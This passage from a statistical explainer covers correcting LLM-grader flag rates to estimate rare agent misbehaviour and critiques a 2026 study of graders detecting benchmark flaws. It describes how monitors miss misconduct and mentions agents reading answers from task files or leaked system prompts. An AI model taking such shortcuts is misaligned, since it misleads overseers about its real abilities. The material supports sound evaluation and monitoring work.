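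Here "graded" is the number of transcripts in the new batch, and "negatives" and "positives" are the numbers of hand-labelled transcripts used to estimate the two error rates. Suppose the validation used 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, and the new batch has 10,000 transcripts. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also adds a few imaginary successes and failures and cuts off impossible values, runs from 0% to 2.1%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact would give 0.6% to 1.4%. About 87% of the variance comes from estimating specificity, even with 1,000 labelled negatives.

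For the same reason, Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how many labels of each kind to collect. In this example, labelling about 35 negatives for every positive would give the narrowest interval for the base rate. A team that also wants to know how much the grader misses would need many more positives than this ratio provides.

### What a negative estimate means

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. A true rate can't be negative, so the result must come from chance or a wrong specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three hand labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

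Measured specificity can also be too low because the validation used harder negatives. In the running example, if a team took its false-alarm rate from matched negative controls and the grader wrongly flagged 3 in 20 of them, the corrected rate would be −19%.

Many researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, does this when the flag rate is below 3.2%. That cut-off comes from 3 false alarms among 94 negatives, and its Wilson interval is 1.1% to 9.0%. The study's bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty by drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds, as well as resampling the papers.

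A zero produced this way does not mean that the behaviour is absent, so the report should also give the original estimate and the upper limit. Averaging estimates that include these zeros over many batches would also overstate the rate, because the negative errors no longer offset the positive ones.

### Correcting with hand labels from the same population

The main alternative needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The team grades every transcript, labels a uniform random sample of them by hand, and uses the sample to measure how far the grader's average is from the human one. This is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version, PPI++, calculates

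base rate = positive rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in labelled sample)

λ controls how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. At 0 the estimate uses only the hand labels, and at 1 it is the original PPI estimate. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts have hand labels, and 14 of those are positive. The grader flags 3.2% of the labelled sample but only 2.7% of the other 9,000. The difference suggests that the sample has, by chance, more than its share of positives. Using the best λ, about 0.26, lowers the estimate from 1.4% to 1.3%.

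Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variances for these methods and prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ more precise than PPI. Applying their formulas to the running example, with the 10,000 transcripts as a sample from a larger population, shows that two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the grader:

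| Method, with 1,000 hand labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.63 |
| PPI | 0.49 |
| PPI++ | 0.28 |
| Stratified sample (all 278 flagged, 722 unflagged) | 0.19 |

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is less precise than hand labels alone because it has to estimate the grader's average error. In 1,000 transcripts, the grader and the human disagree on about 22 but only 10 are positive, so the error is harder to measure than the base rate.

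The gain from PPI++ depends on R², the squared correlation between the hand labels and what the grader's verdicts predict. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, matching the precision of n hand labels alone takes at least (1 − R²)n hand labels with a grader, however many transcripts it grades. With an R² of 0.70, for example, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings match 200 human ratings. The running example's grader has an R² of 0.63 at a base rate of 50%, 0.22 at 1% and 0.03 at 0.1%, so it can save at most 63%, 22% and 3% of the hand labels in a uniform sample, respectively.

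The stratified sample does better because it chooses where to spend the labels. It is a simple case of the two-stage doubly robust estimator, in which the grader reads everything and people label a random subset with known chances of selection. Each transcript starts with a predicted probability of being positive, based on the grader's verdict and anything else known about it, such as its length. For each labelled transcript, the estimator then adds a correction:

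(hand label − prediction) / chance of selection

The estimate is the average of all the predictions and corrections. It is "doubly robust", meaning that it is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The team sets the selection chances itself, so a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but not biased. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) adds the condition that no transcript's own label may influence its prediction.

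They also warn against recalculating an ordinary interval after every new label and stopping when it looks decisive. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of 200 simulated audits. A confidence sequence, an interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but was wider.

### When these methods go wrong

PPI needs hand labels from the population whose rate the team wants. In a balanced validation set, 50% of transcripts would be positive but the grader would flag only 41%, so PPI would add the nine-point difference to the measured 2.78% and report a base rate of 11.8%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 1% because it does not use the validation set's base rate, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

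All these methods also reproduce mistakes in the hand labels. The careful labeller described earlier, who recognises 90% of positives and 99% of negatives, would mark 1.89% of transcripts positive. With those labels, PPI++ would converge on 1.89% as the sample grew, and its interval would narrow until it excluded the true rate. Guerdan and colleagues also object that PPI treats a single human rating per item as the truth even when several answers are reasonable.

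### Two tests with common behaviours

GLIDE is a software library for combining hand labels with model verdicts. The *Case Study* in its documentation uses R-Judge, a set of 568 agent transcripts that experts marked as safe or unsafe. The base rate of unsafe transcripts was 52.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 65.5%. In 1,000 simulations, a stratified version of PPI++ with 100 hand labels gave estimates that were on average as precise as those from 157 hand labels alone. At a base rate of 1%, 100 hand labels would contain only about one positive.

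Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The "base rate" here is how often people preferred the first chatbot, which was 45% to 52%. With 10% of the votes (41 to 49) used as hand labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Those labels alone, without a judge, would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the textbook formula. PPI++ therefore gave clearly narrower intervals than PPI, and PPI than Rogan–Gladen, but the results don't show that any of the corrections saved labelling.

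Chen and colleagues' simulations go no lower than a 10% base rate, so neither test is direct evidence about rare behaviours.

### When no flag is confirmed

Suppose a team grades 5,000 transcripts, people review every flag, and they confirm none. The review removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer matters. For a transcript to produce a confirmed flag, it must be positive and the grader must catch it, which happens with probability

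base rate × sensitivity

By the rule of three, this probability is at most about 3/5,000, so

upper bound on base rate = 3 / (5,000 × sensitivity)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on base rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.075% |
| 45% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 0.30% |
| Unknown | None |

If the grader's sensitivity is 80%, a result of zero is as informative as finding no positives in 4,000 hand-labelled transcripts. If the sensitivity is unknown, it could be close to zero, and the behaviour could be common.

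The sensitivity has to come from an earlier validation, because the new batch contains no confirmed positives. One option is the lower bound of 45% from a stratified sample with no misses. If both the sensitivity and the 3 in the rule of three come from 95% limits, the combined claim has at least 90% confidence. For 95% overall, the team can use 97.5% limits for both, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

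If reviewers confirm only 90% of the true positives they see, the effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% and the bound rises to 0.083%. The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the 5,000 transcripts were 50 runs of each of 100 tasks, and the behaviour occurred in either all or none of a task's runs, the bound for new tasks would be closer to 3% or 4%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help when the grader raises no flags. Its numerator is then zero or negative for any specificity, so the corrected estimate is no positives, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the quality gate described earlier, which raised no flags on conversations with confirmed defects.

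Positive controls would probably have exposed that gate, because it would have passed conversations with known defects. When the grader flags nothing, the controls show that it was working. Catching 20 of 20 controls puts a lower bound of 86% on sensitivity, which in turn gives an upper bound of 0.07% on the base rate, but only for behaviour like the controls. To cover other forms and harder natural cases, the team can label a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If it finds no positives in 300, the bound is about 1%, which is weaker but does not depend on the grader's sensitivity.

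### Comparing two models

A team that runs the same grader on two models may find different flag rates even if the models behave identically. One model might write longer reasoning that triggers more false alarms, or describe its actions less openly, so that the grader misses more. In this example, the team validates the grader on model A and uses the same error rates to correct all three models:

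| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 80% | 98% | 2.78% | 1.0% |
| B | 1.0% | 80% | 97% | 3.77% | 2.3% |
| C | 1.5% | 40% | 98% | 2.57% | 0.7% |

Model B appears to misbehave more than twice as often as Model A, although their true rates are equal. Model C misbehaves most often of the three but appears to misbehave least often.

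There is evidence that graders' errors vary in this way. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* reports that language-model graders tend to favour longer outputs, particular styles and outputs from their own model family. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis does not show that length caused the drop, but an agent that takes more steps could still get a lower score for the same work.

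In their own partly simulated test with four agents, applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to every agent gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. A doubly robust estimate that used randomly chosen hand labels for each agent had a bias below 0.3 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction widened that gap to 33 points (interval 19 to 49). Separate corrections for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma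 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's sensitivity and specificity, along with the difference between the models in Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A large difference is a reason not to share a correction between models, but when the behaviour is rare, sharing one can mislead even if the difference is small. Models A and B differ by only 0.01 in J, yet this more than doubles B's corrected rate. The team should therefore compare the specificities directly, with enough labelled negatives from each model to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

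Reviewing every flag from both models and comparing the confirmed ones is often easier, and it removes the false alarms. Per 10,000 transcripts, A would have 80 confirmed flags and C would have 60. If the team knows only that the grader's sensitivity is between 40% and 80% for each model, A's true rate could be from 1% to 2% and C's from 0.75% to 1.5%, so the team can't yet tell which model misbehaves more. To find out, it needs to label unflagged transcripts from both models, concentrating on the strata where misses are likely.

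## A published validation examined step by step

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, published in July 2026 by Jeff Mohl, Nelson Gardner-Challis and colleagues, uses many of the methods described so far. It tests graders that look for flaws in benchmarks instead of misconduct by agents. It reports the hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives for every grader, so readers can check how much weighting changed the results.

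### Four flaws and a four-point scale

A benchmark score is misleading if agents can pass without the relevant skill, or fail despite having it. The team looked for four causes of this in transcripts:

| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access | The agent can obtain the answer without doing the task | Asked to run some code and report a label from the resulting plot, an agent read the label in the plotting script |
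| Tool failure | A tool or service that the task requires does not work | A required website no longer exists |
| Answer-format ambiguity | The instructions do not make clear what form the answer should take | The scorer accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue" |
| Guessing vulnerability | There are few enough plausible answers that guessing can succeed | An agent that could not read a plot guessed between the two countries in the data |

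The team wrote a grader prompt for each flaw and ran each one on both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used Inspect Scout, an open-source transcript analysis tool that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs.

People and graders used the same scale: 0 for no evidence of the flaw, 1 for possible evidence, 2 for a clear violation that did not affect whether the agent passed, and 3 for a clear violation that did. For yes/no statistics, 2 and 3 counted as positive, so cases with only possible evidence counted as negative.

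### Separate development and test sets

Five people shared the labelling and discussed ambiguous cases. They made 770 labels for the development set without seeing any grader's output. The team used these labels to revise the prompts, then froze the prompts before running them on the test set.

The test set contained new tasks from two development benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). It also contained three benchmarks that the development set lacked: KernelBench (writing fast code for graphics processors), CVE-Bench (attacking vulnerable web applications) and Tau2 (customer-service conversations). This is a harder test than a random split, because a prompt can't do well on the new benchmarks just by fitting the quirks of the old ones.

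Mohl and colleagues describe the development set as a fully labelled random sample, but by their own counts, reviewers labelled only 45 of 580 transcripts for guessing and 198 of 299 for tool failure. The description is nearly right for the ground-truth access flaw, for which reviewers labelled 298 of 299.

### Violations made on purpose

Clear violations were scarce in the development transcripts, so the team made more. For ground-truth access, it put the correct solution in the agent's system prompt, told the agent not to reveal it, and removed the system prompt from the transcript before grading. For tool failure, it replaced a working tool with one that returned an error or timed out, or removed the tool. For answer format, it had a language model rewrite task instructions to leave out details such as file names and units. The team checked 15 of these rewrites and rated 13 of them 2 or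 higher, so even a deliberate edit did not always produce a clear violation.

Guessing was the hardest flaw to create without changing the task. The team had little success making agents guess in CORE-Bench, so they instead reduced ordinary multiple-choice questions to two options.

The ground-truth cases had a different problem. Every agent in the contaminated runs had the solution, but many still did the task honestly, and some failed with their own solution. The transcripts from these runs rarely showed clear evidence of the leak. The graders flagged almost every case in which the team instructed agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online, but Mohl and colleagues consider these cases much less realistic.

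A run is therefore not a positive control just because the agent had an opportunity to cheat. If the team had counted every contaminated run as a positive, it would have blamed the graders for missing cheating that was often absent from the transcript. The team used the synthetic cases only for development and left them out of every performance figure.

### Raw counts and weighted results

For the test set, the team split each benchmark's transcripts by whether a grader had flagged them and aimed to label 25 from each group. It fell short of its target of 100 verified positives, with 62 for ground-truth access, 20 for answer format, 19 for guessing and 10 for tool failure.

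These are the results for GPT-5.4. Mohl and colleagues do not list their weights, so the table gives average weights that reproduce their published sensitivity and specificity:

| Flaw | Hits | Misses | Raw sensitivity | Weight if flagged | Weight if unflagged | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access | 52 | 10 | 84% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 70% (58% to 84%) |
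| Answer format | 14 | 6 | 70% | 1.0 | 6.9 | 25% (13% to 51%) |
| Guessing | 18 | 1 | 95% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 93% (80% to 100%) |
| Tool failure | 9 | 1 | 90% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 74% (42% to 100%) |

Verification bias makes the raw figures too high, most of all for answer format. GPT-5.4 flagged only about 38 of the 895 transcripts, and reviewers apparently labelled all of them, so its 14 hits need no scaling up. They labelled only 125 of the roughly 857 others, so the six misses found there represent about 41 in total. Sensitivity is therefore about 14 out of 55, or 25%.

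For guessing, the two weights are close and there was only one miss, so weighting hardly changes the result. The tool-failure estimate also depends on a single miss, but that miss represents about seven transcripts. Without it, the estimate would have been 100%, and a second miss would have lowered it to just under 60%.

Weighting raised specificity, as expected. For GPT-5.4's answer-format grader, it rose from 83% to 97%. Its precision was still only 37%, and precision for tool failure was 16%, so about five of every six tool-failure flags were wrong.

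### Problems with the weights

The sampling plan requires a different weight for each benchmark, because 25 transcripts are a larger share of a small benchmark than of a large one. The published results suggest the team instead used one weight for all flagged transcripts and another for all unflagged ones. In all 16 rows of test results, the published precision equals the unweighted share of flags that reviewers confirmed, which would be very unlikely if the weights varied by benchmark.

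This could change the 25% sensitivity figure considerably. Suppose reviewers labelled 25 unflagged transcripts in each benchmark. If all six misses came from CVE-Bench, which has 80 transcripts, each would represent at most 3.2 transcripts, and sensitivity would be at least 42%. If all six came from Tau2's 228 retail conversations, each could represent up to nine, and sensitivity could be as low as 20%.

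The weights also seem to differ between graders. Reviewers labelled the same transcripts for both graders, so the estimated number of positives should be the same for each. But the published answer-format results imply about 55 positives in the GPT-5.4 row and 90 in the Sonnet row. This would happen if the team recalculated the weights from each grader's own flags instead of using the probabilities with which it sampled the transcripts.

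The effect appears in the results for combining the two graders. Mohl and colleagues report that flagging a transcript when either grader flagged it raised answer-format sensitivity to 61% but produced more false alarms. The table row for that result implies about 70 positives. With the GPT-5.4 weights, the same labels give a sensitivity of about 50%, so the second grader still helps, but less than the published figure suggests.

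The same combination's row for tool failure contains a simpler error. It lists 9 hits, 9 misses, 52 false alarms and 105 correct negatives, a total of 175, but reviewers labelled only 167 transcripts. The other tool-failure rows all contain ten positives, so the number of misses should be 1. The published sensitivity of 78% also fits one miss, so only the printed count appears to be wrong.

### A kappa of 0.74 with a sensitivity of 25%

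GPT-5.4's answer-format grader has the second-lowest sensitivity of the eight combinations of model and flaw but the second-highest kappa, 0.74, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

This is possible because sensitivity depends only on whether each rating is at least 2, whereas the team calculated kappa on the full scale, with quadratic weights that penalise large gaps most. If a reviewer gives a 2 and the grader gives a 1, the grader has missed a positive, but this counts as the smallest possible disagreement in kappa. Kappa also rises when the grader correctly distinguishes 0 from 1, which has no effect on sensitivity.

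For example, the weighted answer-format counts are 14 hits, 41 misses, 24 false alarms and 816 correct negatives. Suppose the reviewers and the grader agreed on every correct negative, rating half of them 0 and half 1. Suppose also that the reviewers rated every miss 2 and the grader rated it 1, with the ratings reversed for every false alarm. Quadratic-weighted kappa would be about 0.9, although the grader would still miss three in four positives. Kappa on the yes/no verdicts alone would be 0.26.

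The real ratings were less tidy but probably had some of this pattern. Reviewers rated cases involving the persistent ambiguity in KernelBench's instructions as possible rather than clear violations, so the sample contained 1s for the grader to match.

Mohl and colleagues explain how they reweighted hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, but not whether they reweighted kappa, so the 0.74 could describe either the whole test set or only the enriched sample. They call it "weighted agreement", which could refer to either the sampling weights or the quadratic weights. A report that uses both needs to name each one. The published figures can't be used to work out which sample the 0.74 describes, because a kappa of 0.74 is possible with or without the sampling weights.

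### Differences between runs, models and benchmarks

Repeated runs of GPT-5.4's ground-truth grader on the development set had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.74, so the same model and prompt did not always give the same rating. A transcript close to the threshold could be a hit in one run and a miss in the next. If the published sensitivity intervals came from only one run, they might not reflect this variation.

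Kappa between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet was only 0.18 on tool failure in the test set. This is not directly comparable with the 0.74 for reruns, which concerns a different flaw and different transcripts. A fairer comparison uses ground-truth access in the development set for both. There, the two models agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people (kappa with people was 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for Sonnet). Changing the model therefore reduced agreement more than rerunning it did, but by less than the gap between 0.74 and 0.18 suggests.

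Even so, the models shared many of their misses. Of the 32 positives that reviewers found for ground-truth access in the development set, GPT-5.4 missed 15 and Sonnet missed 17. Both models missed the same 12, which no rule for combining their flags could have recovered. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about eight misses.

Many of the disagreements between models were systematic. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out some software packages so that agents have to install them. Given the same prompt and additional context, GPT-5.4 often marked the resulting difficulties as tool failures, while Sonnet correctly treated them as part of the task.

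Another consistent error occurred on Tau2. In one conversation, a customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the service agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 rated this 3 for ground-truth access because the number also appeared in the reference solution. Sonnet and the human reviewer rated it 0. The development set contained no conversations of this kind, so the team could not correct the error before freezing the prompts.

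On CVE-Bench, both models flagged almost every transcript for ground-truth access, probably because the tasks ask agents to find information that is supposed to be secret. An unfamiliar format could also make a grader miss flaws, which would be harder to notice than these false alarms. Pooling results across benchmarks can hide both problems, but the samples were too small to measure sensitivity well for each benchmark.

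### How the labels may have affected the results

Reviewers could see the graders' output when they labelled the test set, which may have anchored their judgement. The team did not collect the blind labels needed to measure any such effect.

The development labels offer only a rough comparison. Reviewers made them without seeing any grader's output, and GPT-5.4 caught 53% of ground-truth positives there, compared with 70% in the test set. Graders usually do better on the data used to tune them, so anchoring could explain part of the increase. But the test set also contained different benchmarks, and Sonnet's sensitivity fell from 47% to 42%.

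Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may also have missed violations, but the published intervals do not account for this error. The team used 80% as a conservative figure for human sensitivity when planning the study. If reviewers found every positive among the flagged transcripts but only 80% of those among the unflagged ones, GPT-5.4's sensitivity would fall from 70% to 65% for ground-truth access and from 25% to 21% for answer format.

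Some of the measured misses may come from differences between the reviewers' rubric and the grader's prompt. Under the rubric, an "unclear or unspecified" answer format earned a 2. The final prompt reserved a 2 mainly for instructions with at least two reasonable interpretations that would lead to meaningfully different answers. A grader that followed its prompt could therefore give a 1 where a reviewer gave a 2. By contrast, a single connection error was enough for a 2 under the tool-failure prompt, while the rubric required failures that could plausibly affect the evaluation's validity. This difference may have produced some of the grader's many false alarms.

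Mohl and colleagues report that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a violation, but the study includes no measure of agreement between reviewers. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a kappa of 0.40 between a grader and the reviewers reflects a poor grader or an unclear definition.

### Recomputing the planning figures

Before labelling, the team calculated how many transcripts it would need to read to rule out a high violation rate. If people confirm every flag and find no violations, the number needed for 95% confidence is

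transcripts = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rate × sensitivity)

Rounded up, this gives

| Rate to rule out | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 3% | 99 | 124 | 199 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

The published figures for a rate of 5% are correct. For 2.5%, Mohl and colleagues give 99 transcripts with perfect sensitivity and 199 with a sensitivity of 50%, but those are the figures for a rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes 119 and 239 transcripts respectively, about 20% more.

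They also state that 100 positives would measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. With the normal approximation they say they used, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 points. A margin of 8.5 points would be right for a sensitivity of 75%. Their separate lower bound of 77.8% also fits a margin of about 7 points. This mistake made the plan slightly too cautious, whereas the one about the 2.5% rate made it too optimistic.

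Their calculations for estimating a violation rate are correct. With a sensitivity of 80%, 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within about 4.7 percentage points and a rate of 40% to within about 8. But for a rate of 1%, the same formula gives a margin of 1.5 points, which is larger than the rate itself.

The assumed grader sensitivity mattered more than either arithmetic mistake. Mohl and colleagues chose 50% as a conservative value and concluded that about 120 graded transcripts would be enough to rule out a violation rate of 5%. GPT-5.4's measured sensitivity for answer format was 25%, which raises the requirement to 239 transcripts, or to 460 if the sensitivity is 13%, the lower end of its interval. Ruling out a rate of 1% with a sensitivity of 25% would take about 1,200 transcripts with no confirmed violations.
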